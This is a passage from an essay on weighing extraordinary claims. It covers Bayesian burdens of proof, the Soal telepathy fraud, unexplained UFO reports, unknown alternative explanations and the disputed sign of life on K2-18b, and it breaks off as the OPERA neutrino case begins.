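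The two editors would differ in other ways. Suppose the evidence for a strange claim has a likelihood ratio of 500. The first editor puts the claim's odds at 1 to 2, or one chance in three, and might suggest funding another experiment. The second puts them at 500 to 1, so he must call the claim almost certainly true and still refuse to publish it. His rule gives the right decision about publication, but his odds would be useless to anyone deciding what to do next.

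The first editor can also adjust more easily. If an unrelated discovery raised the claim's prior odds to 1 to 50, she would need a likelihood ratio of only 1,000. The second editor would still require 20,000 until he changed his rule.

Combining the two methods is the worst choice because it counts the claim's strangeness twice. An editor who gave the claim prior odds of 1 to 1,000 because it was strange, and then required final odds of 20,000 to 1 for the same reason, would need a likelihood ratio of 20 million. A higher standard on top of a low prior makes sense only if there is a separate reason for it, such as the harm a mistake would do.

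## What does a sceptic have to prove?

Either of those editors can reject a paper without saying what went wrong in the experiment. Many sceptics want to go further. Someone who hears about Hasted's spoon might reply "You haven't shown that Geller did it by thought", "He could have switched the spoons" or "He switched the spoons". People often slide from one of these replies to the next, but the replies need very different amounts of support.

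In 1987, after falling out with the sceptics' committee he had helped to found, Truzzi wrote that a true sceptic is an agnostic, who says that the claimant has not proved the claim and carries on using established science. The agnostic asserts nothing and so has nothing to prove. But a critic who blames a particular trick or error has to show that it could have produced the result and probably did. Truzzi used the term "pseudo-skeptics" for critics who deny a claim but accept no burden of proof themselves. He added that some explanations offered as ordinary are themselves extraordinary, such as the suggestion that a UFO was a giant plasma.

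Pigliucci gives an example of what Truzzi disliked. In March 2004 the crew of a Mexican military aircraft photographed strange lights near Campeche. Local scientists and an astronomical society confidently but wrongly attributed them to meteor fragments, electrical flares in the atmosphere, sparks of plasma and weather balloons. Robert Sheaffer, an investigator from the sceptics' committee, looked into the case and found that the lights were flares from a group of oil wells.

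Anyone who had said only that the lights probably had an ordinary cause would have been right. That statement is safer than any of the four explanations because it is true if any of them is, or if the cause was some other ordinary thing. Pigliucci uses this point against Truzzi's agnosticism. It makes sense to suspend judgement about whether the number of stars visible from Rome tonight is odd or even, but a new UFO report is very likely to have an ordinary cause, and we can say so before anyone investigates. This is still a claim, as Truzzi could answer, but background knowledge can support it without evidence about the particular case. The two men also disagree less than they seem to, since Truzzi accepted in *Zetetic Ruminations on Skepticism and Anomalies in Science* that science gives unproved claims a low probability and in practice ignores them.

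### "It could have been a trick"

It is less clear what a sceptic has to prove when replying that a trick was possible. Finding an opportunity to cheat doesn't show that anyone cheated, but Truzzi wrote that it makes an experiment much weaker evidence and usually disproves the claim that the experiment was airtight.

Suppose a woman reads messages in sealed envelopes. She would succeed 80 per cent of the time if her power were real, and the experimenter says a cheat would succeed only once in 10,000 attempts, so the likelihood ratio is 8,000. A critic then discovers that she was alone with the envelopes for ten minutes, and estimates that one subject in 20 would have used the time to open them. The ratio falls to 16, which makes the evidence much weaker even though the critic hasn't shown that she opened them.

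But the estimate of one in 20 needs support. The critic should be able to show that someone could open and reseal those envelopes in ten minutes, and give some reason to think that people in her position do such things. Saying only that anything could be a trick adds nothing, because the prior probability of deception already includes that possibility.

S. G. Soal, the London mathematician who tested Mrs Stewart, later faced a well-supported suggestion of this kind. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal*, he began testing two thirteen-year-old Welsh cousins in 1955. Investigators caught them signalling with coughs, sniffs and a creaking chair, but in later tests they scored two and a half times what chance predicts while standing 99 feet apart on a playing field. The psychologist C. E. M. Hansel suggested that they were using a whistle too high-pitched for adults to hear, which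 Soal called absurd. In 1959 the statistician Chris Scott hid such a whistle under his shirt, worked it by squeezing a bulb with his arm, and convinced other investigators that the method was practical.

Scott had shown that the boys could have done it, but nobody showed that they did. When a BBC programme recorded them to detect such signals, they knew about it, gave no signals and scored no better than chance. Truzzi accepted that if a known cheat has another opportunity to cheat, we may reasonably conclude that he probably took it. The coughs and sniffs therefore make it more believable that the boys used a whistle than if they had a clean record.

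Pigliucci and Boudry use the legal theorist Henry Prakken's distinction between global and local burdens of proof. Whoever wants to establish the main point carries the *global burden* throughout the discussion. *Local burdens* arise on single points along the way. A lawyer who alleges that a witness has financial ties to the defendant must support the allegation, whichever side has to prove the case as a whole. Soal had the global burden of showing that the boys were telepathic. Hansel took on a local burden when he proposed the whistle, and Scott went some way towards meeting it. If Scott's whistle had failed, Hansel would have lost that argument, but Soal would still have had to show that the boys were telepathic.

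### The accusation against Soal

Soal was already famous for his tests of Basil Shackleton, which he ran with K. M. Goldney between 1941 and 1943. Shackleton sat in one room. In the next, an experimenter held up a number from 1 to 5 at a hole in a screen to show the "agent" on the other side which of five animal cards was the target. Only she knew the order of the cards. Shackleton wrote down his guesses, which matched the *next* target far more often than expected by chance. Witnesses attended, and the investigators posted handwritten copies of the score sheets to the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad.

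In August 1955 the journal *Science* published an attack on this work and on the American research of J. B. Rhine by George R. Price, a research associate in medicine at the University of Minnesota. Price had once believed in extrasensory perception, or ESP, but changed his mind after reading Hume on miracles, according to survivalafterdeath.info. He agreed that neither chance nor error could explain the best results. Time's *science challenge to psi* quoted his conclusion that the results left over "are dependent on deliberate fraud or mildly abnormal mental conditions". He described several ways Soal could have cheated. He also proposed tests that he thought would exclude fraud and satisfy "the most hostile, pigheaded and skeptical critics", as quoted by the Parapsychology Foundation. The tests included mechanical safeguards and a jury of twelve, most of them sceptics.

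*Science* printed the replies in January 1956. Soal thought Price's test would convince people only for a time. He wanted many more investigators to find high-scoring subjects, which he thought would make the suspicion of collusion "as extinct as the dodo". Rhine (1956), in *Comments on "Science and the Supernatural"*, welcomed the publicity and ridiculed the idea of a hoax lasting half a century. He agreed with Price that ESP contradicted the mechanistic view of nature, but concluded that this view had to give way.

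In *Compatibility of Science and ESP* (1956), the psychologist Paul Meehl and the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that Price needed two premises, that ESP is incompatible with modern science and that modern science is complete and correct. They rejected both. Price had said, for example, that distance weakens every known signal but does not weaken ESP. They replied that nobody knew how strong a signal ESP required, so distance might weaken the signal enormously and still leave enough. They compared Price to someone who called Michelson and Morley liars because their measurements of light conflicted with the physics of the time. They also thought it irresponsible to allege fraud without trying to verify it.

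The physicist P. W. Bridgman suggested a third possibility. He would sooner doubt his own understanding of probability than believe in ESP. Price (1956), in *Where Is the Definitive Experiment?*, had a good answer. Soal had alternated between runs in which the agent knew the cards and runs in which she did not. A flaw in probability theory should have affected both, but only the first kind gave high scores, and the second gave what the theory predicts.

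Price defended his accusation by saying that it would be difficult to prove in 1955 that one person had whispered to another in 1945. He withdrew part of it in *Apology to Rhine and Soal* (Price, 1972), where he wrote that letters from Rhine had convinced him that he had been "highly unfair" to Rhine. He also wrote that he suspected he had been similarly unfair to Soal.

### What the score sheets revealed

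By then there was already some evidence against Soal, as Scott, who helped uncover more, recounts (Scott (1988), in *S.G. Soal*). In 1956, when critics asked for the original records, Soal admitted he had lost them. An agent named Gretl Albert had reported seeing him change 1s into 4s and 5s during a session. Soal kept this allegation out of print by threatening to sue, but published it himself in 1960. In 1973 Scott and P. Haskell found statistical signs of these changes in three of the forty sittings, including the one Albert had described. The changes could account for all of Shackleton's success in those three. Most parapsychologists who commented still defended Soal.

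Betty Markwick's evidence, published in 1978, persuaded them. Working from the copies posted to Broad, she found that Soal had reused long sequences of target digits from earlier sessions. Some of the repeated sequences had extra digits inserted, nearly all of which matched Shackleton's guesses. Soal had probably left gaps in his lists and filled them in once he knew what Shackleton had written.

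Unlike Price's argument, this evidence could distinguish fraud from telepathy, because the two predict different numbers of matches between the extra digits and Shackleton's guesses. If Shackleton was telepathic and guessed one card in four correctly, the chance that ten innocently inserted digits would all match his guesses is about one in a million. If Soal inserted the digits to create matches, nearly all of them should match.

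Markwick's 1978 paper concerned only the Shackleton series, but Jaynes used the Stewart data in his calculation. In 2018 Markwick and Donald West reported that most of the surviving Stewart score sheets were copies that Soal had made afterwards, some with imitated signatures. Soal's assistant Frederick Bateman said that one signature in his name was a forgery. On the few originals, Markwick found irregular ink or alignment in some of the digits that produced correct guesses.

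One minor suspicion may have been mistaken. In 1971 R. G. Medhurst could not find Soal's target digits in the table of logarithms Soal had named as their source. A later study, *Soal's Target Digits*, did find statistical links between the digits and the table. But even if the digits came from the table, that would not explain why the inserted ones matched the guesses.

### Was Price justified in 1955?

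Markwick's discovery doesn't settle this, since a guess can be right without being reasonable. Price was entitled to say that nobody had shown ESP to exist. He also had good grounds for thinking fraud more probable than telepathy, because experimenters sometimes cheat and there was no agreed case of telepathy. *Extrasensory Perception* (1956), an editorial signed D.W. that accompanied the replies, accepted that a conflict with established science makes ESP highly improbable, but pointed out that new evidence could make it probable again.

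This also answers the comparison with Michelson and Morley. Other physicists could build the apparatus and repeat the experiment, so fraud soon became a poor explanation of the result. Price was asking parapsychologists for something similar. But Meehl and Scriven were right that he overstated ESP's conflict with physics. If ESP might use some unknown signal, its prior probability should be higher than if it broke a well-tested law, although it could still be well below that of fraud.

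Price's argument was weaker when he suggested that particular people had cheated. It is more likely that somebody cheated or blundered than that a named man did, and a false accusation can ruin a career. He could instead have written that Soal's precautions did not rule out fraud by the experimenter, a claim his arguments supported, and asked for the original records.

Hansel's attempt shows how risky it is for a sceptic to specify how the cheating was done. In the late 1950s he proposed that the agent had secretly swapped cards. Soal replied, correctly, that this could not explain all the results, and he won on that point even though he had tampered with the data.

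### Can a charge of fraud be impossible to refute?

Meehl and Scriven pointed out that if we should always believe that witnesses are lying rather than believe in ESP, we should also believe that Price's sceptical jury is lying, which would make the jury pointless. Price answered that this would be a reason for a larger jury. Like Babbage's witnesses, enough independent jurors could outweigh even a very low prior for ESP, though not if the same trick fooled them all. Meehl and Scriven thought an untrained jury would be like twelve clergymen judging a cardsharps' convention.

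Price's suspicion was legitimate partly because, like the sceptic in the allegory about David Blaine, he had said beforehand what would change his mind. Someone who responded to every successful test by accusing the testers of being part of the conspiracy would have no right to ask for experiments.

Critics may still consider fraud before they have evidence of it. Beauregard (1978), in *Comments on Marcello Truzzi's Paper*, objected to treating the hypothesis of fraud as unscientific when there is no evidence for it. He had a point, since any calculation like Jaynes's has to give fraud some probability. But giving fraud some probability is different from claiming that it happened.

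Some parapsychologists have handled their own suspicions better than Price did. Roe (2018) describes how colleagues came to doubt the rat experiments of Levy, a researcher who worked for Rhine. Levy reported that the rats received pleasurable brain stimulation more often than a random generator should have delivered it. His colleagues secretly wired the computer to make a second record. If it had matched Levy's, they would have had to drop the charge. The second record showed purely random output, and Levy admitted to Rhine that he had falsified that study, though he insisted that his earlier results were real.

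In *A Report of a Visit to Carl Sargent's Laboratory*, the British psychologist Susan Blackmore describes watching thirteen telepathy sessions at Cambridge in 1979 and considering four explanations: leaked information, error, cheating and a real effect. The design ruled out leaks. She saw several mistakes, mostly in the procedure for choosing targets at random, but could not tell what had caused them. An explanation from Sargent's team or a fresh analysis of the raw data might have told her, but she got neither. She could say that the results were unreliable, but had too little evidence to say that anyone had cheated.

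### Explain one, and you must explain them all

Proponents can reply that an event is unexplained if a sceptic offers no explanation, and they soon bring up another case if the sceptic does explain it. At the end of the exchange in *Science*, Rhine wrote in *The Experiment Should Fit the Hypothesis* that critics could set aside all of Soal's work and his own without seriously weakening the case for ESP. After 1978, according to Scott, parapsychologists cited different experiments. Truzzi thought some claimants behaved as though a critic had to disprove every piece of evidence ever offered. He mentioned Cesare Lombroso, who defended a medium by remarking that wigs do not disprove the existence of real hair.

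Lombroso was right that the existence of wigs doesn't prove that all hair is false, but we have excellent independent evidence of real hair. If every head examined so far had turned out to have a wig on it, the unexamined heads would be poor evidence for real hair.

A mistaken explanation can be worse for the sceptic than none. *Burden of Proof* describes two UFO hunters on French television looking at a round mark on a mountainside. Other people had suggested that mushrooms or a party had made it. The men argued that mushrooms do not grow so regularly and that a party would have left cigarette ends and cans. They treated each failed explanation as support for a spacecraft.

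The failure of one ordinary explanation does make a spacecraft slightly more likely. Suppose the men first gave the spacecraft a probability of 0.1 per cent, mushrooms 20 per cent, and other ordinary causes 79.9 per cent. Ruling out mushrooms raises the spacecraft's probability to only 0.125 per cent, because the other ordinary causes gain in the same proportion. The sceptic has lost the argument about mushrooms but can still say that nobody has shown that a spacecraft landed.

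Sceptics can also avoid the endless list by agreeing with the claimant in advance which cases to examine. If the claimant has 100 cases, the two sides could draw ten at random. Suppose investigators find a definite ordinary cause for all ten. If 30 of the 100 cases were genuine, that result would occur only about 2 per cent of the time, so the list is probably much worse than the claimant thought. But if ten were genuine, it would occur about a third of the time. A random sample can discredit a long list as a whole, but it cannot show that every case is false. A claimant who believes that a few cases are much stronger than the rest should therefore name them before the investigation starts.

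### The unexplained remainder

Ufologists often concede that most sightings are mistakes and rest their case on the few that nobody can explain. In November 2024 the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office, which investigates such sightings for the US Department of Defense, reported on 757 cases it received between May 2023 and June 2024. It attributed 292 to ordinary objects such as balloons, birds and drones, though some of these attributions were subject to a final review. Another 444 had too little information to analyse, and 21 seemed odd enough to deserve further study. The office said it had found no evidence of extraterrestrial technology.

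A ufologist could truthfully call 465 of the 757 cases (61 per cent) unexplained, but nearly all of these lacked the information needed to explain them. If a pilot reports a light without recording its direction or how long it lasted, investigators may be unable to tell a planet from a drone.

Suppose that 1,000 sightings all have ordinary causes, but 600 of the reports are too sketchy to use. If investigators identify the causes of 95 per cent of the other 400, they will still leave 620 cases unexplained. That many cases can remain unexplained without any alien spacecraft, so their number is no evidence for one.

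The 21 unexplained cases deserve more attention. They are about 7 per cent of the 313 that investigators could analyse, which is surprising only if competent investigators rarely fail to recognise ordinary objects in good reports. The office could measure how often they fail by having someone secretly launch balloons and drones, then mixing the resulting reports with the rest. If investigators failed to identify one planted object in fifteen, we should expect about 21 unexplained cases among 313 ordinary ones. If they failed to identify only one in a thousand, 21 would be far too many and the cause would need investigating, though it could still be something ordinary, such as a new type of drone.

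Ufologists can fairly reply that a single genuine spacecraft would be enough and that it could be among the 21, but then they have to argue from the details of that case. The Campeche lights were also unexplained until Sheaffer investigated them.

### When doubters demand an answer to everything

People who reject well-supported accounts use the same argument in reverse. They collect details that the accepted account has not explained and conclude that it must be false. *In the space of reasonable doubt* (Vorms and Hahn, 2019) mentions people who doubt that the Earth is round or that al-Qaeda planned the attacks of 11 September 2001, and notes that many conspiracy theories wrongly assume that the burden of proof lies with the official account.

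Investigators first had the burden of showing who planned the attacks. Once they have done so, a doubter who raises a new point has the burden of proof for that point. Pigliucci and Boudry give the example of people who say that climate scientists agree with one another only to protect their funding. That is a specific allegation about the scientists' motives, so those who make it have to produce evidence. They tried to do this with emails taken from the University of East Anglia. Pigliucci and Boudry think the emails revealed more about the accusers' paranoia than about any misconduct.

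Correct explanations leave some contradictions too. Suppose an investigation collects 5,000 details about a crime, and 1 per cent of them are wrong because witnesses misremembered or clerks wrote down the wrong time. About 50 details will then contradict the rest, even if the investigators have identified the right culprit. A doubter who publishes only those 50 can make a sound case look weak.

An anomaly is evidence against the accepted account if it is more probable on a rival account. If it is ten times as probable on the rival, odds of a million to one in favour of the accepted account fall to 100,000 to one. Several independent anomalies of this kind could overturn the accepted account. But someone who doubts that account needs a rival specific enough to make the anomaly probable, and must also count the evidence that the rival explains badly.

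Vorms and Hahn ask why such stubbornness seems unreasonable in a conspiracy theorist but admirable in the juror played by Henry Fonda in *Twelve Angry Men*, who refuses to convict until the jury has gone through the prosecution's case in detail. Part of their answer is that a man's life depends on the verdict, so a small doubt is enough to prevent a conviction. The juror also questions the testimony that the prosecution's case depends on. If the witnesses could not have seen what they described, little evidence against the defendant remains. Most of the conspiracy theorist's 50 contradictions, however, could be real without changing who committed the crime.

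## Can every alternative explanation be excluded?

A claimant who tries to rule out every ordinary cause is relying on Sherlock Holmes's rule about eliminating the impossible. The *Popi M* judges rejected that rule because nobody could list everything that might have sunk the ship. The reasoning is sound if the list of possibilities is complete. If you have emptied two of a desk's three drawers without finding a letter, you can conclude that it is in the third only if you already know it is in the desk.

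Anyone can make a list of explanations complete by adding "something else" at the end. Hasted's spoon may have bent because Geller had weakened it, or Geller may have switched it, Hasted may have misremembered, a mental power may have bent it, or something else may have happened. If Hasted ruled out the first three, he would be left with a mental power or something else, and he could not investigate a cause that nobody had described.

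### The best of a bad lot

In his 1989 book *Laws and Symmetry*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised this problem for *inference to the best explanation*, the practice of comparing the available explanations and believing the best one. The comparison covers only explanations someone has thought of. These may all be false, in which case the winner is merely the best of a bad lot. To believe the winner, we also need a reason to think the truth is probably among the candidates, and comparing them cannot provide one.

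Another philosopher, Peter Lipton, replied that scientists use background knowledge to rank theories, so they could not rank them reliably unless most of that knowledge was true. He argued that they acquired this knowledge by choosing the best available theory in earlier disputes, so choosing the best must often lead to the truth. This is a reasonable defence of much of science, but it doesn't help someone who says that a spoon was bent by thought, because the background knowledge that Lipton defends makes that claim improbable.

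Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) presents historical evidence that scientists miss good alternatives to their theories. One of his examples is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity, in which every part of the body sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. Stanford argues that it never occurred to Darwin that parents and children might instead be alike because both grew from the same hereditary material. He finds similar gaps in the work of later biologists, and concludes that today's scientists are probably overlooking good alternatives to their own fundamental theories.

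Far more people look for alternatives today than in Darwin's time, which weakens the comparison. Stanford's argument also supports both sides of a dispute about a strange phenomenon. A claimant can say that established physics may be wrong, and a doubter can reply that the phenomenon may have an ordinary cause nobody has thought of, just as Massey overlooked the false flap on the slate.

### Does a failed search for rivals count as evidence?

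Scientists sometimes support a theory by saying that people have looked hard for an alternative and found none. Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger defended this reasoning in a 2015 paper, *The No Alternatives Argument*. They assumed that we don't know how many alternatives exist, that a search is more likely to fail if there are few, and that a theory is more likely to be true if it has few alternatives. From assumptions like these, they proved that a failed search raises the theory's probability.

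Suppose a problem is equally likely to have few possible solutions or many. The theory is 80 per cent likely to be true if there are few and 20 per cent likely if there are many, so its initial probability is 50 per cent. A long search for an alternative has a 90 per cent chance of failing if there are few solutions and a 30 per cent chance if there are many. If the search fails, the probability that there are few solutions rises to 75 per cent, and the theory's probability rises to 65 per cent.

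But the search may have failed because the problem is hard. If it would fail 85 per cent of the time even when many solutions existed, its failure would raise the theory's probability only from 50 to 51 per cent. Dawid and his co-authors included difficulty in their model and recognised that it limits the argument. To get much support from a failed search, scientists need separate evidence that they would probably have found an alternative if one existed. An audience at a magic show has the opposite evidence, since it knows that people usually fail to work out good tricks.

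Oriti (2017), in *No alternative to proliferation*, points out that a theory may also win because it received more attention before its rivals' strengths had time to emerge. He works on quantum gravity, where experiments can rarely decide between theories, and he thinks physicists should develop as many serious alternatives as they can, even to a theory that is doing well. If nobody has seriously looked for an alternative, the lack of one is not evidence that none exists.

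Oriti is less worried by alternatives that are merely possible. He takes their existence for granted, and thinks physicists must at least partly develop one before it gives them a reason to distrust the current theory. This is sensible advice about what to work on, because nobody can test a theory that does not exist, but it is less convincing as advice about what to believe, since an event can have a cause that nobody has proposed yet.

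### What remains after the known causes

In *Deconstructing Alien Hunting*, Kipping and Wright (2023) worked out how probable an unknown alternative can be before it defeats a claim. They were writing about extraterrestrial life, but their argument applies to any claim that relies on ruling out the alternatives.

Kipping and Wright first explain why astronomers resort to elimination. Asking whether aliens *could* have caused an observation is useless, because sufficiently advanced aliens could cause anything. Finding nothing doesn't rule aliens out either, because they might be hiding. Astronomers therefore look for something that no known process can produce. Kipping and Wright call this "a kind of Sherlock Holmes philosophy" and object that our knowledge of nature is incomplete, and that any large survey will contain some readings that a known process produces only rarely.

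Suppose astronomers are certain that no known process caused a signal. The cause is then either alien life or an unknown alternative. Let *u* be the probability that it is an unknown alternative, so the probability of alien life is 1 − *u*. If the astronomers want odds of at least *O* to 1 in favour of life before they announce it, they need

(1 − *u*) / *u* > *O*

which rearranges to

*u* < 1 / (1 + *O*)

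*u* must be below 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent, for odds of 10 to 1, and below about 1 per cent for odds of 100 to 1.

These limits are generous, because nobody is ever certain of having excluded the known causes. If the odds are *R* to 1 that no known cause was responsible, the odds in favour of life become

(1 − *u*) / (*u* + 1/*R*)

If *R* is 20, the odds reach 10 to 1 only when *u* is below about 4.5 per cent. If *R* is 10 or less, the odds cannot exceed 10 to 1, even if unknown alternatives are impossible.

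Now suppose that a claim has a prior probability of 0.001, and that unknown ordinary causes together have a prior of 0.01. Investigators exclude every known cause, and the evidence is equally probable under both of the remaining explanations. The probability of the claim is now

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01) = 1/11

or about 9 per cent. By excluding the known causes, the investigators have made the claim about 90 times more probable than it was, which is a real achievement. But an unknown ordinary cause is still ten times as probable as the claim. Here *u* is about 91 per cent, whereas a claimant who wanted odds of 10 to 1 would need it to be below 9.1 per cent. This is the same problem as with *h* and *t* in the card-guessing experiments, except that *t* now consists entirely of causes that nobody can name.

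Kipping and Wright go too far in concluding that if *u* is above the limit, it is "fundamentally impossible" to establish alien life. They assume that the data can only rule out known processes, and cannot help to distinguish aliens from an unknown process. If the data can distinguish them, we have to multiply the odds by another likelihood ratio. In the worked case, an observation that was 100 times more probable under the claim than under unknown ordinary causes would raise the odds from 1:10 to 10:1.

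### Can anyone estimate the unknown?

The condition is of little use to someone who has no idea what *u* is. *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround* (2026) concludes that if astronomers leave open how often ordinary causes produce a false sign of life, life becomes the better explanation only after an extraordinarily large number of detections.

An unreliable test with a known error rate is much more useful than a test whose error rate could be anything. Suppose astronomers find the same apparent sign of life on every planet they examine. They do not know how common life is, so they treat every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. If they know that ordinary causes produce the sign on half of all planets, five detections in a row give a likelihood ratio of about 10 in favour of life. If they treat every rate as equally likely for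 the ordinary causes too, they need more than 12,000 detections in a row for a similar ratio, because each one could also mean that the ordinary causes are common.

In the 2023 paper *Confidence of Life Detection*, the philosopher Peter Vickers and several colleagues applied Stanford's problem to the search for life. They argued that for most signs of life astronomers might report, scientists have not thoroughly explored the possible alternatives. Plants produce oxygen on Earth, for example, so astronomers hoped that it would reveal life elsewhere. Kipping and Wright note that researchers have since identified several ways a lifeless planet could produce it, and that there may well be more. Finding methane as well would help, but a telescope might be unable to separate the light of a dried-out planet with oxygen from that of a moon with methane.

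Vickers and his colleagues thought it would be misleading to put a precise number on such poorly explored possibilities. They recommended describing confidence in words, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. But anyone who announces that life is the probable explanation has still assumed that *u* is below one half, and it's better to state this assumption so that others can dispute it.

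### A sign of life on K2-18b

In April 2025 a team of astronomers reported a possible sign of life on K2-18b, a planet about 2.6 times as wide as Earth that orbits a small red star. In *New Constraints on DMS and DMDS in the Atmosphere of K2-18 b* (2025), Madhusudhan, Constantinou and colleagues favour the view that it is a "hycean" world, with an ocean beneath a hydrogen-rich atmosphere. When the planet crosses in front of its star, a little starlight passes through the atmosphere, and each gas absorbs particular wavelengths. The team had already used the James Webb Space Telescope to find methane, carbon dioxide and a weak hint of dimethyl sulfide (DMS), which on Earth comes from living things, especially in the sea.

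The 2025 paper used one crossing, observed in mid-infrared light. It tested for 20 molecules and found notable evidence for only two, DMS and the related dimethyl disulfide (DMDS), which it could not tell apart. At least one of them had to make up more than about ten parts per million of the atmosphere, roughly 10,000 times its level on Earth.

They described the evidence as "three sigma". Luck alone would produce a three-sigma result about three times in 1,000 in a simple test, but they had converted their three-sigma figure from a likelihood ratio. In their main analyses, the data were about 17 to 45 times more probable if the atmosphere contained DMS, DMDS or both than if it contained neither. The model with neither was otherwise identical and included methane and carbon dioxide, but no other gas that could absorb much of this light, so the ratio is not evidence against molecules that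 both models left out.

This ratio is also not enough to conclude that there is life on K2-18b. The dips in the starlight must be real, DMS or DMDS must have caused them, and living things must have produced the gas. If the first condition had a probability of 80 per cent, and each of the others had a probability of 50 per cent given the ones before it, the probability of life would be 20 per cent.

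Critics soon disputed the first two steps. In *Insufficient evidence for DMS and DMDS in the atmosphere of K2-18 b*, Luque, Piaulet-Ghorayeb and colleagues (2025) combined the new observation with the earlier near-infrared ones. The table gives the likelihood ratios, including those from a later study by members of the original team.

| Analysis | Light used | How many times more probable the data are with the molecules than without |
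|---|---|---|
| Madhusudhan and colleagues | Mid-infrared | 17 to 45 |
| Luque and colleagues, with the first team's processed data | Near- and mid-infrared | 0.7 |
| Luque and colleagues, with their own processing | Near- and mid-infrared | 10 to 16 |
| Binet and colleagues, five versions of the data | Mid-infrared | 9 to 270 (DMS alone) |

With the first team's processed data, the full set of observations counted slightly against the two molecules. Luque and colleagues also found that ethane, a simple gas that forms when starlight breaks up methane, fitted about as well. Ethane and DMS both contain methyl groups (carbon atoms with three hydrogens each), so they absorb some of the same wavelengths. Luque and colleagues also thought the dips in the mid-infrared light looked too large, because producing them would take an atmosphere hotter than the planet's distance from its star seems to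 allow. However, the first team's temperature estimate was uncertain enough to include cooler values.

The two teams also disagree about how much more data they need. Madhusudhan and colleagues thought one to three more crossings could raise the significance to four or five sigma. Luque and colleagues estimated that just distinguishing the predicted dips from a flat line at three sigma would take about 26 more, give or take 13. The telescope can usually observe only four crossings a year.

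### Instrument faults, other molecules and lifeless chemistry

In September 2026 members of the original team answered some of the criticism. Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2026) compared ten planets in *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets*. They reasoned that an instrument fault should leave similar marks on the data from every planet, while random noise should leave no pattern. K2-18b resembled two other cool planets of about the same size, and these three differed from the other seven, which were all too hot or too large for life.

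This is evidence against a fault that affects every observation. A fault that appears only in certain kinds of observation could go undetected, and the team had only one mid-infrared crossing for each planet. The comparison is also weak evidence for life in particular. If three similar planets have similar spectra, all three may have life, or atmospheres of this type may produce complicated molecules without it.

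The survey also made it harder to identify the molecule. Binet and colleagues tried more than 150 substances. In both of the original team's versions of the K2-18b data, ten passed the threshold for a good candidate, and chloroethane fitted better than DMS. Only DMS, diethyl sulfide and chloroethane passed in all five versions they examined. Ethane, Luque and colleagues' best-known alternative, did not pass in any version, so it does poorly on the mid-infrared data alone. Binet and colleagues also cite an earlier search of more than 650 molecules, by some of the same researchers, in which DMS was the most likely explanation if the signal comes from the planet.

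Even if it is DMS, life may not have produced it. Madhusudhan and colleagues discussed two ways DMS could form without life. In laboratory experiments, ultraviolet light or electric sparks have produced DMS from gas mixtures containing methane and hydrogen sulfide. Other researchers reported in 2024 that they had found signs of DMS on a comet, which presumably has no life.

The team's answer about comets is convincing, because a comet is tiny compared with a planet's atmosphere and the heat of the impact would break up the molecule. Their answer about chemistry is weaker. They note that the experiments need hydrogen sulfide, which they did not detect, and that DMS lasts only minutes in those experiments and no more than about a day in Earth's air. But their explanation of how living things could maintain so much DMS on K2-18b relies on models in which the gas survives much better there, partly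 because the star's ultraviolet light is less destructive. That would help DMS from a lifeless source too, though some of the protection appears only when there is a lot of the gas. The team asked for more experiments on lifeless sources in dry, methane-rich atmospheres. Until somebody does them, it is hard to argue that *u* is below 9 per cent.

Astronomers still disagreed about K2-18b in late 2026. *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (2026) explains the planet as a small relative of Neptune, without needing DMS. *A Hycean Interpretation of K2-18b* (2026) supports the ocean but accepts that the observations do not settle even whether there is carbon dioxide. *Organosulfur Chemistry on sub-Neptunes* (2026) describes the statistical evidence for DMS and DMDS as highly disputed. Astronomers have no plans to observe another crossing of K2-18b in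 the mid-infrared, and they plan to do so for only one of the other nine planets in the survey.

### What can critics fairly ask of a claimant?

Nobody can examine an explanation that does not exist yet, so it would be unfair to demand that a claimant refute every possible one. Critics can expect a claimant to address the alternatives that someone has proposed. Astronomers have a seven-level scale for reports of life, reproduced in *Life on the Edge* (2025), that includes this requirement at two levels. At level four, researchers must show that all known non-biological sources of the signal are implausible in the environment where it was found. At level six, they need new observations that rule out alternatives proposed after the announcement. People often think of new alternatives once a claim is public, as happened with K2-18b. The K2-18b claim is still near the bottom of the scale because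 astronomers have not agreed that there is a signal.

A claimant can also search for explanations missing from the list, for example by asking hostile specialists to find a new one and giving them the data, time and money to try. If they failed, that would be much better evidence against an unknown alternative than an invitation that nobody took up.

Astronomers can sometimes exclude a whole class of causes without knowing its members. Wright (2021), in *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, applies this to flashes of light. A natural source has to be large to be visible from another star system, and light from its far side reaches us later than light from its near side. If the source is 300 kilometres deep, even an instantaneous flash will seem to last about a thousandth of a second. A flash lasting a billionth of a second would therefore rule out almost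 any natural source of that size, including those that nobody has imagined. Wright mentions one exception, a jet of matter moving towards Earth at close to the speed of light, and astronomers would also have to rule out human lasers. But a critic who proposed a new natural source would have to explain how it could produce such a short flash.

A claimant can help their case most by predicting something that the other explanations do not. For K2-18b, seeing the same dips in another observation would make noise a less likely explanation, but it would not distinguish DMS from another molecule that absorbs the same light. Dips at other wavelengths, where DMS absorbs and the other candidate molecules do not, could distinguish them. Even those dips would not show that anything was alive, because DMS absorbs light the same way whether it comes from plankton or lifeless chemistry. To support a claim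 of life, the team would have to predict something that living things would do and that chemistry alone probably would not, which is what the seventh and last level of the scale requires.

The claimant has to make the prediction before looking, and even then an unknown alternative might produce the predicted result by coincidence. If the prediction picks out one of 100 outcomes, and ordinary causes don't make that outcome likelier than the others, this would happen about one time in 100. If the claim and the unknown alternatives were equally probable beforehand, a successful prediction would make the claim about 100 times as probable as the alternatives, even if nobody had identified them.

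## How have claimants and critics tested surprising results in practice?

Some claimants have no prediction, only a measurement that ought to be impossible. OPERA, a group of physicists who study neutrinos (particles that pass through rock almost unhindered), got such a measurement in 2011. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, fired a beam of neutrinos at OPERA's detector, 730 kilometres away under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. The neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have, which is impossible according to Einstein's theory of relativity.

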